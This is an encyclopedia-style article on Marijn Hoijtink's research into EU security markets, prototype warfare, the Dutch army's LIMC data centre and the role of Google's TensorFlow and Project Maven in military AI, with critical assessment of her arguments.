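# Marijn Hoijtink on military AI and the politics of emerging security technology

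## Hoijtink's career and the idea of "emerging" security technology

Marijn Hoijtink is an international relations scholar at the University of Antwerp who studies how companies, officials and armed forces make, sell and justify security and military technology. Her early research examined the European Union's market for civil security equipment, such as airport scanners and border sensors, and her later research examines artificial intelligence (AI) in war. Throughout, she has paid close attention to technology that its promoters call "emerging", meaning that they expect it to have large effects that nobody can yet demonstrate.

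Hoijtink received her doctorate from the University of Amsterdam in January 2016 for the thesis *Securing the European 'Homeland'*. She taught at Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam before moving to Antwerp, and the Dutch Research Council funded her work on military AI, according to her profile at The Conversation. She and Matthias Leese produced the 2019 book *Technology and Agency in International Relations*.

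Most of the projects that the University of Antwerp lists under Hoijtink's name are about what happens when commercial technology companies become involved in war. PLATFORM WARS examines how firms such as Google, Meta and Amazon change the way armed forces think about, practise and regulate violence. Start-Up Warfare examines technology companies' dealings with NATO militaries and how these affect civilian harm and democratic control, while a related project examines how European startups establish new norms of war. Another project is about Turkey, because research on arms production has mostly focused on Western states and their large contractors. She and Lauren Gould of Utrecht University lead a study, running from 2025 to 2029, that traces military algorithms from the programmers who build them to the harm civilians suffer in Ukraine and Gaza. Deadly Design is about the engineers of autonomous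 weapons.

Hoijtink takes most of her concepts and methods from two academic fields, critical security studies and science and technology studies (STS). Scholars in critical security studies ask how people come to treat something as a threat, who gains from that definition and who is harmed by it. They would ask why security checks came to focus on airports, who sells the scanners and which travellers the guards pull aside, whereas a conventional analyst might ask which scanner finds explosives best. Van Hardeveld (2025), in *Google's expansion into security*, states the field's shared premise that defining insecurity and developing technology are both political acts. STS is the social study of how people make scientific knowledge and technologies, and of the politics embedded in them. It has led security researchers to study laboratories, technical standards and field tests, which international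 relations scholars had largely overlooked.

Hoijtink now applies both fields to algorithmic warfare, in which algorithms interpret data and recommend or select targets and actions. Many of these algorithms use machine learning, in which a computer derives its rules from large numbers of examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

### The European market for civil security

The market that Hoijtink first studied began as a political compromise. In an interview with The Correspondent, a journalism site, she traced it to the European Commission's attempt around 1996 to create a single market for defence equipment. Defence budgets were falling after the Cold War, but member states rejected the idea because defence touches national sovereignty. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the proposal was revived as one for "civilian security", a term that dates from around 2003 and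 gave the EU a plausible role.

The European Commission's *Security Industrial Policy* (2012) shows that the term had come to cover aviation, maritime and border security, the protection of infrastructure, counter-terror intelligence, crisis management, physical protection and protective clothing. The Commission valued the EU market at between €26 billion and €36.5 billion in 2011, with about 180,000 employees. Public authorities did most of the buying, and legislation largely set the requirements for private buyers, so demand depended heavily on what governments had decided to regard as dangerous.

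EU research money helped to build the supply side. The European Commission's *Security research catalogue* (2014) gives €1.4 billion for security research between 2007 and 2013, under the Seventh Framework Programme, the EU's general research budget. *Market Forces*, a report by the Transnational Institute, a campaign group, gives €1.7 billion for 2014 to 2020. Martin-Mazé (2020), in *The power elite of security research in Europe*, puts the total since 2004 at roughly €3.5 billion. These are large research budgets but small beside the market. Spending from 2007 to 2013 averaged €200 million a year, under one per cent of the Commission's estimate of the market for 2011. If EU institutions shaped the market, they did so more by choosing topics, writing standards and bringing buyers and sellers together than by how much they spent. Industry took part in those choices. Hoijtink told The Correspondent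 that major arms and technology companies had an institutionalised lobby in Brussels and sat at the table when officials made security and innovation policy.

In *Capitalizing on emergence* (2014), published in *Security Dialogue*, Hoijtink asks what made this market look like a sound investment. She drew on observations at security trade shows and stakeholder workshops, and on the scholar Melinda Cooper's idea of "economies of emergence". An emergent threat, in this sense, is one whose form nobody can specify in advance, such as a new method of attack or a crisis that spreads through connected systems. A product designed for one known danger looks inadequate against such a threat. The uncertainty might have been a reason for buyers to wait, but it leads them to favour flexible, adaptive equipment instead. Promoters can present this equipment as lucrative because it has many possible customers.

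Critical scholars call the remaining step, from "this might happen" to "we must pay now", preemption. It means acting as early as possible against threats that officials admit they cannot know but consider potentially catastrophic. On this reasoning, waiting for evidence means waiting until the disaster happens. In *Performing preemption*, De Goede, Simon and Hoijtink (2014) describe expecting the worst and scripting disasters as central to contemporary security culture. They recall that the American commission on the September 11 attacks faulted the security services for too little imagination, which gave speculation official encouragement.

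Hoijtink's most striking example comes from a 2012 trade show in Essen, Germany, where a moderator asked senior officials how they would respond to an attack from outer space. Hoijtink told The Correspondent that the moderator meant actual aliens. The panel discussed the question earnestly for twenty to thirty minutes and had products to suggest. The story shows how speculative discussions at such events could become without anyone objecting. It is weak evidence about spending, since nothing in it links the discussion to a grant or a purchase.

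*Capitalizing on emergence* also claims that "civil" security took over concepts and technologies from the Revolution in Military Affairs, an American-led doctrine of the 1990s which held that sensors, networks and precision weapons would transform war, although the borrowing was complex and sometimes contradictory. Its other claim is that the market was "performative", meaning that describing it helped to bring it about. The Commission's own policy paper illustrates this second claim well. In it, the Commission reported that the world security market had grown nearly tenfold in a decade, from about €10 billion to about €100 billion. It also admitted that the industry had no clear definition, that the main statistical classifications did not cover it and that no European data source existed, and it promised to develop better figures with the help of trade associations. Statewatch's *Security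 industrial policy* records that standardisation projects and public-private partnerships followed. The sales were real, but €4.5 billion of them came from alarm systems, which were not an emerging technology. Policy supplied the idea that alarms, airport scanners and border sensors formed one growing industry in need of support.

In the doctoral thesis, Hoijtink also distinguishes marketization from privatization, which means handing security tasks to companies. Hoijtink uses "marketization" to mean that considerations of trade and market growth enter security policy itself, which strengthens institutions such as finance and trade ministries. The Commission led this process even though it lacked formal powers to legislate. It gave the file to its directorate for enterprise and industry, and the stated "overarching aim" of the 2012 policy was growth and employment in the security industry.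 Hoijtink used the American phrase "homeland security", which European politicians avoided, to make the political character of this process visible again.

### An artificial sniffer dog

In 2011 the EU's call for security research included a topic named "Artificial sniffer", according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. SNIFFLES, one project that won a grant in that call, set out to build a portable device that could detect hidden people, drugs and explosives at borders. The device draws in vapour, gives the molecules an electric charge, traps them, and releases them to a detector in order of mass. Software then compares the pattern with a library of known substances. The whole process takes seconds. The project cost just under €5 million, of which the EU paid about €3.5 million, according to the project listing *SNIFFLES*.

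In CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, the engineers justify the work by citing 160 million border crossings by EU citizens and 120 million by others. They expect all such figures to rise and conclude that new or improved technology is increasingly needed. The passage doesn't compare the cost with that of more dogs and handlers. After 43 months the team had a working prototype that weighed 16 kilograms, twice the target. They had tested it on hidden people and on chemicals that stand in for drugs and explosives. The EU then funded a continuation project to make it smaller and more reliable. CORDIS's *Innovative odour detection technology to secure borders* shows that the EU had meanwhile funded a second artificial sniffer, SNIFFER, with a grant of almost the same size.

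Hoijtink told The Correspondent that dogs could already do this and wondered whether the money would be better spent elsewhere. The remark is a little unfair. The engineers meant the device to complement dogs, whose handlers need rest, and a machine can name the substance, which a dog cannot. Funding two designs at once can also be sensible. Hoijtink (2013) made a broader and more damaging observation in *Security Market Integration in Europe*, that the vast majority of security projects in the Seventh Framework Programme produced neither clear policy nor functioning technology. She therefore cautioned scholars in her own field, who tended to assume that security research was transforming how the EU governs. The Commission had noticed a similar weakness, which it called a gap between research and market. Its remedies included public procurement of research and, where needed, buying prototypes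 itself, so disappointing results became grounds for more support.

### What the word "emerging" implies

Calling a technology "emerging" implies that it will arrive whatever anyone decides, and that a government that has not yet bought it is already behind. The label leads governments to decide how fast to get the technology instead of whether to have it at all.

The 2012 policy paper has both elements. The Commission warned that European firms' share of the world security market could fall from about 25 per cent in 2010 to 20 per cent in 2020 unless it acted, and that Asian competitors were closing the technological gap. But it also expected the market to grow faster than the wider economy. If the market grew by more than a quarter over those ten years, European firms would sell more with a 20 per cent share than they had with 25 per cent, so the forecast was presented as decline even though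 it was compatible with rising sales.

Buyers can come to feel permanently behind. Hoijtink told The Correspondent that authorities race to keep buying the latest technology without knowing whether it works. She also described a lock-in effect, in which authorities that start buying cannot easily go back, and pointed to Europe's overlapping databases on travellers. After the 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in Paris, politicians called for more data, although the attackers were already in France and authorities had not shared the information they held.

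This language matters far more now that it is applied to AI. *Myth, Power, and Agency* (Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues, 2025), a collection of separately signed essays, argues that mythmaking and storytelling sustain the impression that AI in war is inevitable. Hoijtink wrote only the essay on military experimentation, where she remarks that a "highly rhetorical AI technology race" has made armed forces more anxious about how slowly they innovate.

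Raluca Csernatoni makes the argument about geopolitics. She borrows the concept of "Empire" from the philosophers Michael Hardt and Antonio Negri, who used it for a form of rule without a territorial centre, and applies it to the large technology companies. In her account, traditional arms manufacturers mostly served as proxies for their states, whereas companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon have geopolitical influence of their own because they control data, computing power and infrastructure that states need. Talk of AI "disruption" strengthens their position, because governments that fear falling behind may hand them critical functions. Csernatoni leaves open whether these companies hold imperial power themselves or extend that of the United States, and the usefulness of the concept largely depends on the answer. She also called fears of imminent superintelligence speculative and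 short of scientific support, but she made that judgement in mid-2025, and AI has advanced too quickly since then to treat it as settled.

Elke Schwarz, in the same collection, examines the religious and apocalyptic language of technology executives and investors. She argues that people who claim to foresee salvation or extinction gain authority to tell everyone else what to fear and fund. Her examples show that executives and investors talk this way, and they plainly have a financial interest in doing so, but their forecasts can still be correct. Jon Lindsay disagrees with both enthusiasts and sceptics. Using Homer's *Iliad*, he argues that AI increases the need for human judgment, and that the horrors of automated war will come mainly from the anger, rivalry and grief of the people who use the machines.

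### When the threat is real

Some threats and capabilities exist whatever language people use to sell them, as Hoijtink's own later case shows. In August 2006 British police arrested two dozen people over a plan to blow up transatlantic airliners with liquid explosives, which could have killed thousands. In her 2017 article *Governing in the space of the seam*, Hoijtink studies how the plot came to be treated as an exceptional event that demanded immediate action, and how airports then became places to experiment with technology meant to keep them both secure and open. She doesn't need to deny the danger, because even a real plot doesn't settle what to change, for how long, or who should bear the burden.

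When The Correspondent asked Hoijtink whether society had not become less safe, she agreed that deaths from terrorism had risen but noted that they were still few compared with road deaths, and concluded that security spending was a political choice. Her conclusion holds, but the comparison does little to support it. Road deaths vary modestly from year to year, whereas a single attack can kill more people than terrorism otherwise does in many years. The low number of terrorism deaths may also be partly due to the security measures in dispute.

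A similar concession appears throughout the work on AI. The introduction to *Myth, Power, and Agency*, by Csernatoni, Dennis Broeders and Lise Andersen, criticises the belief in AI's unstoppable force, yet describes AI as rapidly becoming decisive in contemporary warfare. The two positions are compatible only if the criticism is of the claim that nobody could choose otherwise. If the criticism meant that the technology does not work, it would contradict that description.

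The critique is therefore well supported when it deals with how choices are framed. It can show that a directorate for industry wrote a security policy, that growth was its declared aim, or that a call for proposals named a machine before anyone had compared it with dogs. But it cannot establish whether a capability works; only trials could show, for example, whether the SNIFFLES team reached its target of a false-positive rate below two per cent. Scholars within the field have raised a related worry about method. *Security as controversy* finds that critical researchers' assumptions about what security is tend to narrow what they study, so that airport security appears as either discourse or practice.

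Hoijtink's newer projects partly address this difficulty. The description of her research on algorithmic warfare at the University of Antwerp criticizes earlier scholarship for focusing on speculative future uses, and says that algorithms have already affected the speed of decisions and the scale of destruction in Gaza and Ukraine. Supporting this claim about the technology's effects requires evidence from the battlefield as well as from trade fairs.

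## Prototype warfare and the experimental way of war

Armed forces have usually bought major weapons in bulk only after officials have written requirements, a company has spent years developing a design, and testers have checked it. Under the military concept of prototype warfare, forces instead field small numbers of unfinished systems early and improve them in use. In *‘Prototype warfare’*, an article in the *European Journal of International Security*, Hoijtink (2022) treats the concept as a sign of a larger change, which she calls the experimental way of warfare.

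Officers use "prototype warfare" to recommend a way of acquiring and using equipment, while Hoijtink uses "the experimental way of warfare" to criticise a whole way of organising war around constant experiment, in which even failure becomes a reason for further trials. The two terms are easy to confuse, and in the conclusion Hoijtink at one point uses "prototype warfare" to mean the experimental way of warfare.

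### From Leonhard to Western armies

Robert Leonhard, a lieutenant colonel in the US Army, coined the term "prototype warfare" in his 1998 book *The Principles of War for the Information Age*. He reasoned that industrial-age technology had changed slowly enough for a country to settle on a design and mass-produce it, but that new technology would arrive too fast for this in the information age. He argued that armies should therefore build limited numbers of prototypes for particular missions and change their training and organisation to match.

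Robert Kozloski, an analyst with the US Navy, revived the idea in 2017 in *The Path to Prototype Warfare*, an article for War on the Rocks. He started from the problem that future wars are hard to predict. One response, which he took from the military scholar Stephen Rosen, is to build and test prototypes to gather information, but delay the decision to mass-produce them. The Pentagon did this with guided missiles in the late 1940s and moved quickly to full production when the Korean War raised demand. Kozloski wanted to go further and use the prototypes in battle, because he thought an enemy facing many unfamiliar weapons would be more likely to prepare for the wrong one.

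By then the US Department of Defense had made prototyping part of its strategy for keeping a technological lead. It had also set up an office, now called the Defense Innovation Unit, that buys from commercial firms under contracts free of most procurement rules. Project Maven was the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone footage with AI, and the general in charge of it, Jack Shanahan, linked it to prototype warfare. The British Army adopted the concept as its main new approach to fighting and stationed an experimental unit in Cyprus. General Mark Carleton-Smith, then head of the Army, wrote that deployed operations would become "the ultimate laboratories for innovation".

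The Dutch defence ministry promoted small, quick experiments in its 2018 innovation strategy and opened "field labs" with startups and universities. Funding for the Dutch army's experimentation unit grew from €250,000 in 2017 to €20 million in 2019, according to *Innovating Algorithmic Warfare* (Gould, Hoijtink and colleagues, 2023).

### The theory behind the experimental way of warfare

Hoijtink calls the experimental way of warfare a "regime", meaning a widely shared way of thinking about and organising war, together with its technologies and practices. She takes this idea from Antoine Bousquet's book *The Scientific Way of Warfare*. Bousquet divides modern war into four regimes, each with its own scientific ideas and a typical machine. The clock is typical of mechanistic warfare, the engine of thermodynamic warfare, the computer of cybernetic warfare, and the network of "chaoplexic" warfare,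 which is named after chaos and complexity theory. In Bousquet's account, people must already think in a certain way to invent the machine and model an army on it, so the machine doesn't create the regime by itself.

Her second source is research on "experimentality", or government by experiment. Normally, evidence that a treatment works justifies intervening. Vinh-Kim Nguyen found that mass HIV treatment programmes in Africa intervened first and then needed evidence to justify doing so. Michelle Murphy studied Bangladesh in the 1970s, where trials and pilot projects spread beyond laboratories and clinics and became a general method of running development. If a project changed nothing, its sponsors concluded that they needed a better experiment, and the funds, staff and equipment for experimenting survived whatever the result.

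Hoijtink argues that military experiment has spread from laboratories and test ranges into exercises, operations and partnerships with startups. She accepts that armies have always experimented, but thinks that constant experiment has now become a goal in its own right. It is also looser than scientific experiment. A controlled trial can show that a device doesn't work, whereas a prototype that soldiers try in the field yields useful data whatever happens. The army expands the project if the prototype works and learns from the failure and tries again if it doesn't, and the units, budgets and contracts remain either way.

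Hoijtink concludes that critics who show that a system doesn't work have little influence over the people running it, who can point to lessons learned or to the next version. Critics with legal or ethical objections often hear that the project is only an experiment. In her account, military intervention also begins to look like an opportunity to learn, which gives governments another reason to intervene. The failures harm people "over there", where Western forces try out their systems.

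The argument is weakest where it moves from claiming that prototype warfare tolerates failure to claiming that it is immune to failure. An army can learn from a failed prototype and then cancel it, so the second claim depends largely on who can end a project and on what grounds. Whether prototype warfare is a new regime is also debatable. Each of Bousquet's four regimes rests on a body of science, while Hoijtink's rests mostly on an attitude to risk that armies borrowed from Silicon Valley. She concedes that prototype warfare does not break completely with the network-centred doctrine of the 1990s, so it could equally be a late form of Bousquet's fourth regime.

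### The Land Information Manoeuvre Centre

Hoijtink's main case is a Dutch army data centre that ran its experiments in the Netherlands and grew out of a plan that lawyers had blocked. In 2019 the army created a unit called JISTARC 109 to practise gathering intelligence from open sources such as social media. Dutch soldiers have broad powers to do this on operations abroad, but at home they must obey the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and need a formal request from another public body. Ministry lawyers therefore objected when the unit wanted to train on the live internet.

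The pandemic gave the army another opportunity. On 19 March 2020, a week after the government announced the first lockdown measures, the commander of the armed forces ordered the creation of the Land Information Manoeuvre Centre (LIMC). Its task was to give the armed forces and civil authorities insight into the crisis "in an experimental form". By the following Monday it had taken over JISTARC 109's staff and was working from the same barracks.

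Some of LIMC's work was useful and uncontroversial, such as predicting which hospitals would run short of respirators and masks. But it also tracked public opinion. Hoijtink lists anti-vaccination groups, QAnon, opponents of 5G and the Dutch Black Lives Matter movement among its subjects. PONT Data&Privacy's *Dutch military collects data on civilians* (2020), a summary of reporting by the newspaper NRC, adds the Yellow Vests and Viruswaanzin, a group that opposed the coronavirus measures. According to Security Management's *Leger beschuldigd van stiekem verzamelen van gegevens*, another summary, the data went into a computer system meant to predict waves of infection or social unrest. LIMC's staff wrote weekly reports on disinformation and alerts about particular events, including a planned demonstration in The Hague, and sent them to the police and the national counter-terrorism coordinator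 without a formal request.

Gould and colleagues reconstructed the internal dispute from 1,600 pages of emails, minutes and orders, which the ministry released after a freedom of information request. Army and civilian lawyers separately warned that LIMC had almost no legal basis, and commanders urged the civilian lawyers to be more constructive. LIMC's staff looked for a way around the GDPR and chose Meltwater, a commercial program that rates public sentiment on a topic, believing they would then not be processing personal data themselves. In August 2020 senior officials told LIMC to stop sending its reports outside the ministry. In October the army's commander nonetheless approved resources for a permanent centre.

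NRC exposed LIMC in mid-November. On 27 November the defence minister, Ank Bijleveld, announced a pause in its data gathering in a letter to parliament. The letter, *Brief van de minister van Defensie* (Ministerie van Defensie, 2020), described the centre as "experimental". Bijleveld later explained that the army had used the crisis to set up an experimental environment because experience with such methods was so important. Parliament wasn't satisfied. In a debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, the MP Salima Belhaj said that the ministry had carried out a military operation on Dutch soil under the guise of an experiment. In answers to the Tweede Kamer, Bijleveld reported that the ministry's data protection officer had concluded that personal data had come in as "bycatch" without any legal basis. She apologised to the people whose statements LIMC had collected.

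Parliament also demanded an independent inquiry. In Onderzoekscommissie LIMC's *Grondslag gezocht* ("Legal basis sought"), published in December 2022, the commission severely criticised the chain of command. LIMC had produced 87 reports in eight months, and its activities would have been unlawful even without any personal data, because the armed forces had deployed themselves at home. The army's leaders had labelled the centre an "experiment" without mapping the legal risks. The commission was milder on privacy. It judged that LIMC had probably processed personal data on a limited scale, mostly inside a media-monitoring tool, and found no sign that staff had searched for individuals or kept profiles of them. This is narrower than the "widespread collection" that Gould and colleagues describe, although some of LIMC's reports did include political opinions that people had expressed in the news.

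### Did the experiment escape criticism?

Journalists, members of parliament and lawyers stopped LIMC, which counts against the idea that military experiments are immune to criticism. But Hoijtink's strongest claim is only about criticism of their effectiveness. The case doesn't refute that claim, because the minister acted on legal doubts and not because LIMC's forecasts were poor. It is stronger evidence against her further claim that armies fend off legal objections by calling a project an experiment. By May 2021 the ministry had told the Tweede Kamer that LIMC's work had no legal basis, and Gould and colleagues later wrote that the "experiment" defence had been only partly successful.

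The aftermath gives more support to Hoijtink's argument. The commission blamed individual leaders but also thought existing law no longer fitted modern threats. It advised the ministry to work on legislation for processing personal data where necessary and to draw up a policy for future experiments. Kajsa Ollongren, a later defence minister, accepted its conclusions in the Ministerie van Defensie's *Brief van de minister van Defensie* (2023) and announced a feasibility study of simulated exercises with fictitious personal data.

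The government then sent parliament a Defence Readiness Bill in June 2026, with an explanatory memorandum that appears in *Regels over de gereedstelling van de krijgsmacht (Wet op de defensiegereedheid)* (Eerste Kamer, 2026). The bill contains a legal ground for processing personal data, according to the privacy assessment on Internetconsultatie.nl, the government's consultation site. According to the site's summary, rules protecting privacy, nature and other interests prevent the armed forces from training enough in their own country. In July the ministry published a draft decree with more detailed rules, *Ontwerp Besluit gegevensverwerking Defensie* (Ministerie van Defensie, 2026).

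LIMC closed, but the ambition behind it survived. Gould and colleagues, writing before the bill, interpreted the commission's advice as "reassembly", in which people rebuild a contested project from its parts. This reading has some merit, but a bill that parliament can amend or reject is very different from an order that ministry lawyers have to deal with afterwards. Russia's war against Ukraine also gave the government reasons for the bill that had nothing to do with LIMC. And if closing a project counts as a stage in its reassembly, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory. One good test, which Hoijtink's article doesn't attempt, would be to look for programmes that failed and then lost their staff, money and purpose.

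LIMC is only indirect evidence of harm abroad, because it gathered data at home. To connect the two, Hoijtink cites Bijleveld's admission that the army turned to the pandemic because it could not try these methods in combat at the time. She also notes that the Dutch army has spoken openly of testing technology in places such as the Sahel during Flintlock, where it has more legal room. But Flintlock is an American-led training exercise, and neither point shows that a government started or prolonged a war to experiment. The difference in protection at home and abroad supports her argument better. Dutch citizens had the GDPR, a national newspaper and their own members of parliament to protect them from LIMC, while people in Mali, where Dutch forces specialised in intelligence and surveillance, had far less protection against the same army. Hoijtink's claim that others bear the failures is therefore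 compatible with the Dutch having been able to stop an experiment on themselves.

Most of her remaining evidence consists of policy papers, speeches, company websites and recordings from trade shows. These sources show that officers in several countries praise failure as a way to learn, but they can't show how often armies scrap what fails, and officers who want funding have reason to exaggerate how much is changing. The joint research has a smaller problem. Intimacies of Remote Warfare, the group at Utrecht University that ran the project with Hoijtink, defines prototype warfare by informality, entrepreneurialism and experimentation. Gould and colleagues report finding the same features in the LIMC documents, so the case may illustrate the definition more than it tests it.

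### The case for fielding prototypes

Military advocates start from the danger of falling behind an enemy. Toby Whitmarsh, a British Army major, and Arnel David, an American adviser to the army's head, made this case in 2019 in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal. They observed that armies change quickly in wartime and slowly in peacetime, and wanted commanders to take calculated risks in routine exercises so that they would be used to doing so when war came. Cost was another reason, since Britain could not afford to replace its tanks and fighting vehicles, which were on average at least twice as old as those of its nearest peers, but could add cheap commercial technology to them. Their best example was a unit in the Middle East that lost its freedom of movement to a new enemy tactic and regained it with sensors and robots found through crowdsourcing. They wrote that this "undoubtedly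 saved lives" but withheld the details for security reasons, so outsiders can't check the claim.

Kaushal and Louth (2026) make a fuller case in *Prototype Warfare in the Maritime Domain*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. They argue that the Royal Navy has too many tasks for its few ships and can't know which war it will have to fight, so it should try out a varied mix of early systems and then standardise the ones that prove useful. In their plan, private investors would pay for the first models, the Navy would contribute crews, test ships and data, and the state would invest heavily only when a design was ready for mass production.

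They have some evidence that early testing helps. In American projects whose teams tried a prototype in realistic conditions before the formal programme began, costs fell. In a sample of 50 acquisition cases they compiled, early operational testing was associated with faster delivery. They admit that they could not measure complexity well, which matters because a simple system is easier both to test early and to finish quickly. Subsea Craft, a maritime technology company, supported the research and is its main case study, and Louth is one of the company's non-executive directors. The paper discloses all this and passed blind peer review, but one sponsor's experience is weak support for a national policy.

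One of Kaushal and Louth's warnings comes close to Hoijtink's. They write that a peacetime navy may get "mutation without selection", in which experimental systems multiply because no enemy exposes the bad ones. They recall a French admiral's complaint that an earlier enthusiasm for torpedo boats had left France with "a fleet of experiments". Hoijtink thinks an endless series of trials is built into the system, but Kaushal and Louth think tougher tests and firm decisions about what to mass-produce can prevent it.

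The war in Ukraine provides evidence for both sides. Ukraine drove the Russian fleet from Sevastopol with sea drones, long-range aerial drones, Neptune missiles that were not fully operational when the invasion began, and British missiles fitted to Soviet-designed aircraft that were not designed to carry them. Kaushal and Louth call this "effectively a force of prototypes", and it is the best evidence that unfinished weapons can win something important. The war also shows that failure can have consequences. Russian electronic warfare forces Ukrainian teams to update their systems about every six weeks, and a drone that no longer works is useless whatever its makers have learned. Hoijtink's picture of experiments that continue whatever their results therefore fits peacetime programmes better than a war for survival. Yet Ukraine's experience doesn't transfer easily to peacetime, when no enemy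 is there to show which weapons fail. Even in Ukraine, the many startups and volunteer groups that build drones have struggled to produce any single model in large numbers.

Ukraine also complicates the question of who suffers from the failures. Kaushal and Louth praise Task Force Kindred, a British effort to equip Ukraine's forces, for the learning it allows. Companies in Britain gain knowledge while Ukrainian soldiers run the risks, much as Hoijtink would expect. But Ukraine is defending itself against an invasion and has asked for the weapons, whereas the people she mainly has in mind never agreed to take part. For trials in Britain, Kaushal and Louth suggest paying testers for the danger, as the Royal Navy pays its divers for each dive. That is reasonable for volunteers, but it doesn't help civilians who live where an army tests an unfinished weapon.

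## Machine learning platforms, startups and military dependence

An army that wants to keep improving its software in use needs somewhere to build, test and correct it. In *Machine Learning and the Platformization of the Military*, Hoijtink and Planqué-van Hardeveld (2022) study the commercial machine learning platforms that serve this purpose. These are modular sets of tools, libraries, data and ready-made models that other people use to build and run machine learning systems. Earlier critics of algorithmic warfare had concentrated on the algorithms. By "platformization of the military", Hoijtink and Planqué-van Hardeveld mean the spread of these platforms as the infrastructure for military decision-making. The article later became a chapter of van Hardeveld's thesis on Google, and other scholars have taken up the term, including Fitzgerald (2025) in *Death by Data*, a study of how American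 forces use phone metadata to choose people to kill.

### What makes software a platform

A machine learning platform is programmable, meaning outsiders can build things on it that its makers never planned. They do this through application programming interfaces (APIs), sets of rules for how one program requests data or functions from another. A developer can request an image-recognition function without understanding the code behind it, but whoever writes the API decides what developers may request. The platform is also modular, so users can add, remove or replace its parts.

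Armed forces use "platform" for a ship, tank or aircraft that carries weapons and sensors. A social media platform is different because its owner makes money by arranging exchanges between users, publishers and advertisers. TensorFlow, the machine learning platform that Google released in 2015, gives developers free access to other people's data, code and models.

Hoijtink and Planqué-van Hardeveld adapt "platformization" from the media scholar Anne Helmond, who described how Facebook's features spread to other websites while data from those sites flowed back to Facebook. The parallel is partial because people can run TensorFlow on their own computers without sending data to Google.

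### Building an object detector

An army that wants software to find lorries in drone video first needs labelled data, meaning many images in which people have marked and named each lorry. Labelling takes a lot of work. TensorFlow offers public datasets that are already labelled, some of them from Google, but ordinary photographs rarely resemble drone video, so the army would still have to label much of its own footage.

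The developers then choose a model. In deep learning, the method TensorFlow mainly supports, a model consists of many layers, each extracting features from the previous layer's output. Training one from scratch is expensive. NASNet, an image model from Google's research team, took thousands of hours on graphics processors that cost between €1,000 and €10,000 each. TensorFlow supplies pretrained layers and whole models, so the developers can take one that already recognises common objects and train it further on lorries. In training, the software makes a prediction, compares it with the label and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error.

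For deployment, the developers use TensorFlow's tools to shrink the finished model so it runs quickly on a device with little memory or battery power. Conditions in the field will differ from those in the training images, so the developers collect new footage, label it and train the model again.

The more layers a model has, the harder it is to work out what it has learned. Hoijtink and Planqué-van Hardeveld criticise a TensorFlow tutorial that proposes to solve this by measuring the model's uncertainty and passing doubtful cases to human experts. This approach wouldn't tell a commander why the software picked out a particular lorry, but it could still prevent some mistakes, and the article offers no evidence that it fails.

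### Google's control over free software

Google publishes TensorFlow under a licence that lets anyone download, change and use it, but the company has considerable influence over the official version. Outside programmers must sign an agreement with Google before they contribute code, and experienced contributors review their work. A Google employee leads the review if Google started the project, and Google's developers run the process for approving major new features. Google also gets something in return for some of its free services. People who train models in the browser version do so on Google's servers, and researchers who borrow its cluster of specialised chips must share their code.

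Google uses TensorFlow in Search, Translate and Gmail, so it benefits when outsiders improve the platform. Hoijtink and Planqué-van Hardeveld seem right to conclude that Google keeps "a certain level of control". But the licence limits that control, because a dissatisfied army could copy the code and develop it without Google.

They also describe the volunteers who improve TensorFlow as "to some extent, complicit" in making military technology. That is harsh on programmers who can't know or veto what others do with a general tool. PayPal uses the same code to detect fraud, and GE Healthcare uses it to improve brain scans.

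### Project Maven

Robert Work, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, announced Project Maven in April 2017. It was meant to turn the Pentagon's enormous stock of surveillance data into usable intelligence quickly, with software that would detect, classify and track objects in drone video. The team expected to pick the best algorithms and deploy them, but much of the data was unusable. Some footage from Reaper drones had position readings printed on the images, and the letters and numbers interfered with the software. Moving the data was also slow. Handlers copied it from hard drives to one system for sorting and to another for labelling, then back onto portable drives to send to a laboratory.

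The first algorithms made many false detections and could barely distinguish men, women and children. Hoijtink and Planqué-van Hardeveld quote an account that puts the accuracy of detections at "only around 50 percent", without defining the measure. It could mean that half of the software's detections were false, which would have wasted the time of analysts who checked them, or that the software found only half of the objects in view, so that analysts who relied on it would have missed the rest. General Shanahan recalled that the team had never trained the software on images of women in full-length burkas, so it had to retrain the software with footage from Afghanistan.

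The Pentagon brought in Google to help with Maven, and they agreed that neither would issue a press release without the other's consent, according to van Hardeveld. Google employees leaked the news in 2018. A company spokesperson said that Google was only providing open-source TensorFlow tools for recognising objects in unclassified data, "for non-offensive uses only". More than 4,000 employees signed a petition against the work, warning that the military could easily use the technology in attacks once it had it. Google stressed that the contract was worth only $9 million, but leaked emails showed that senior managers expected it to grow to as much as $250 million and thought it "directly related" to JEDI, a much larger cloud computing contract. In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the Maven contract, and it later withdrew its bid for JEDI.

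Nobody outside the project knows exactly what Google did. Its engineers may have only explained TensorFlow to Pentagon researchers, or they may have written algorithms using drone video. Hoijtink and Planqué-van Hardeveld acknowledge this, and say only that TensorFlow "was presented as" a way to centralise surveillance data. In the conclusion to the thesis, Planqué-van Hardeveld writes that TensorFlow enabled the Pentagon to centralise and label its data, which is more than the co-written chapter establishes.

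Google soon returned to military work with a contract to supply the Defense Innovation Unit with services such as speech recognition. Hoijtink and Planqué-van Hardeveld also describe a Google strategy of working with the military through startups. Their main example is Labelbox, which sells data-labelling software. A Google-owned fund invested $10 million in Labelbox about a year before the military took an interest in the company, and the US Air Force gave it a contract in May 2020. Because the investment came first, the example is poor evidence that Google planned to reach the Pentagon through startups.

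### The Pentagon's own platforms

After Google left, the Pentagon continued to look for a common platform. In 2019 its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center began work on the Joint Common Foundation, a cloud service with shared datasets, code libraries and development tools. The service opened in early 2021. The Army also started a platform called Coeus, and the Air Force started one called Platform One. Officials hoped to connect them all eventually.

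These platforms centralise data and tools while spreading the work of making algorithms across the armed forces. Their supporters imagined a "soldier coder" who would retrain software at or near the front. Hoijtink and Planqué-van Hardeveld argue that combining centralised data and tools with dispersed development amplifies the violence of algorithmic warfare. They have good evidence for the combination, at least as a description of what officials wanted. Their claim about violence is a prediction, since they don't connect any of these platforms to an attack.

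They also argue that the Pentagon modeled its platforms on TensorFlow. The platforms do resemble it, and officials borrowed Google's talk of "democratizing" AI. But the Pentagon's data sat on separate systems and its staff kept duplicating one another's work, so planners might have designed a shared library without having seen TensorFlow.

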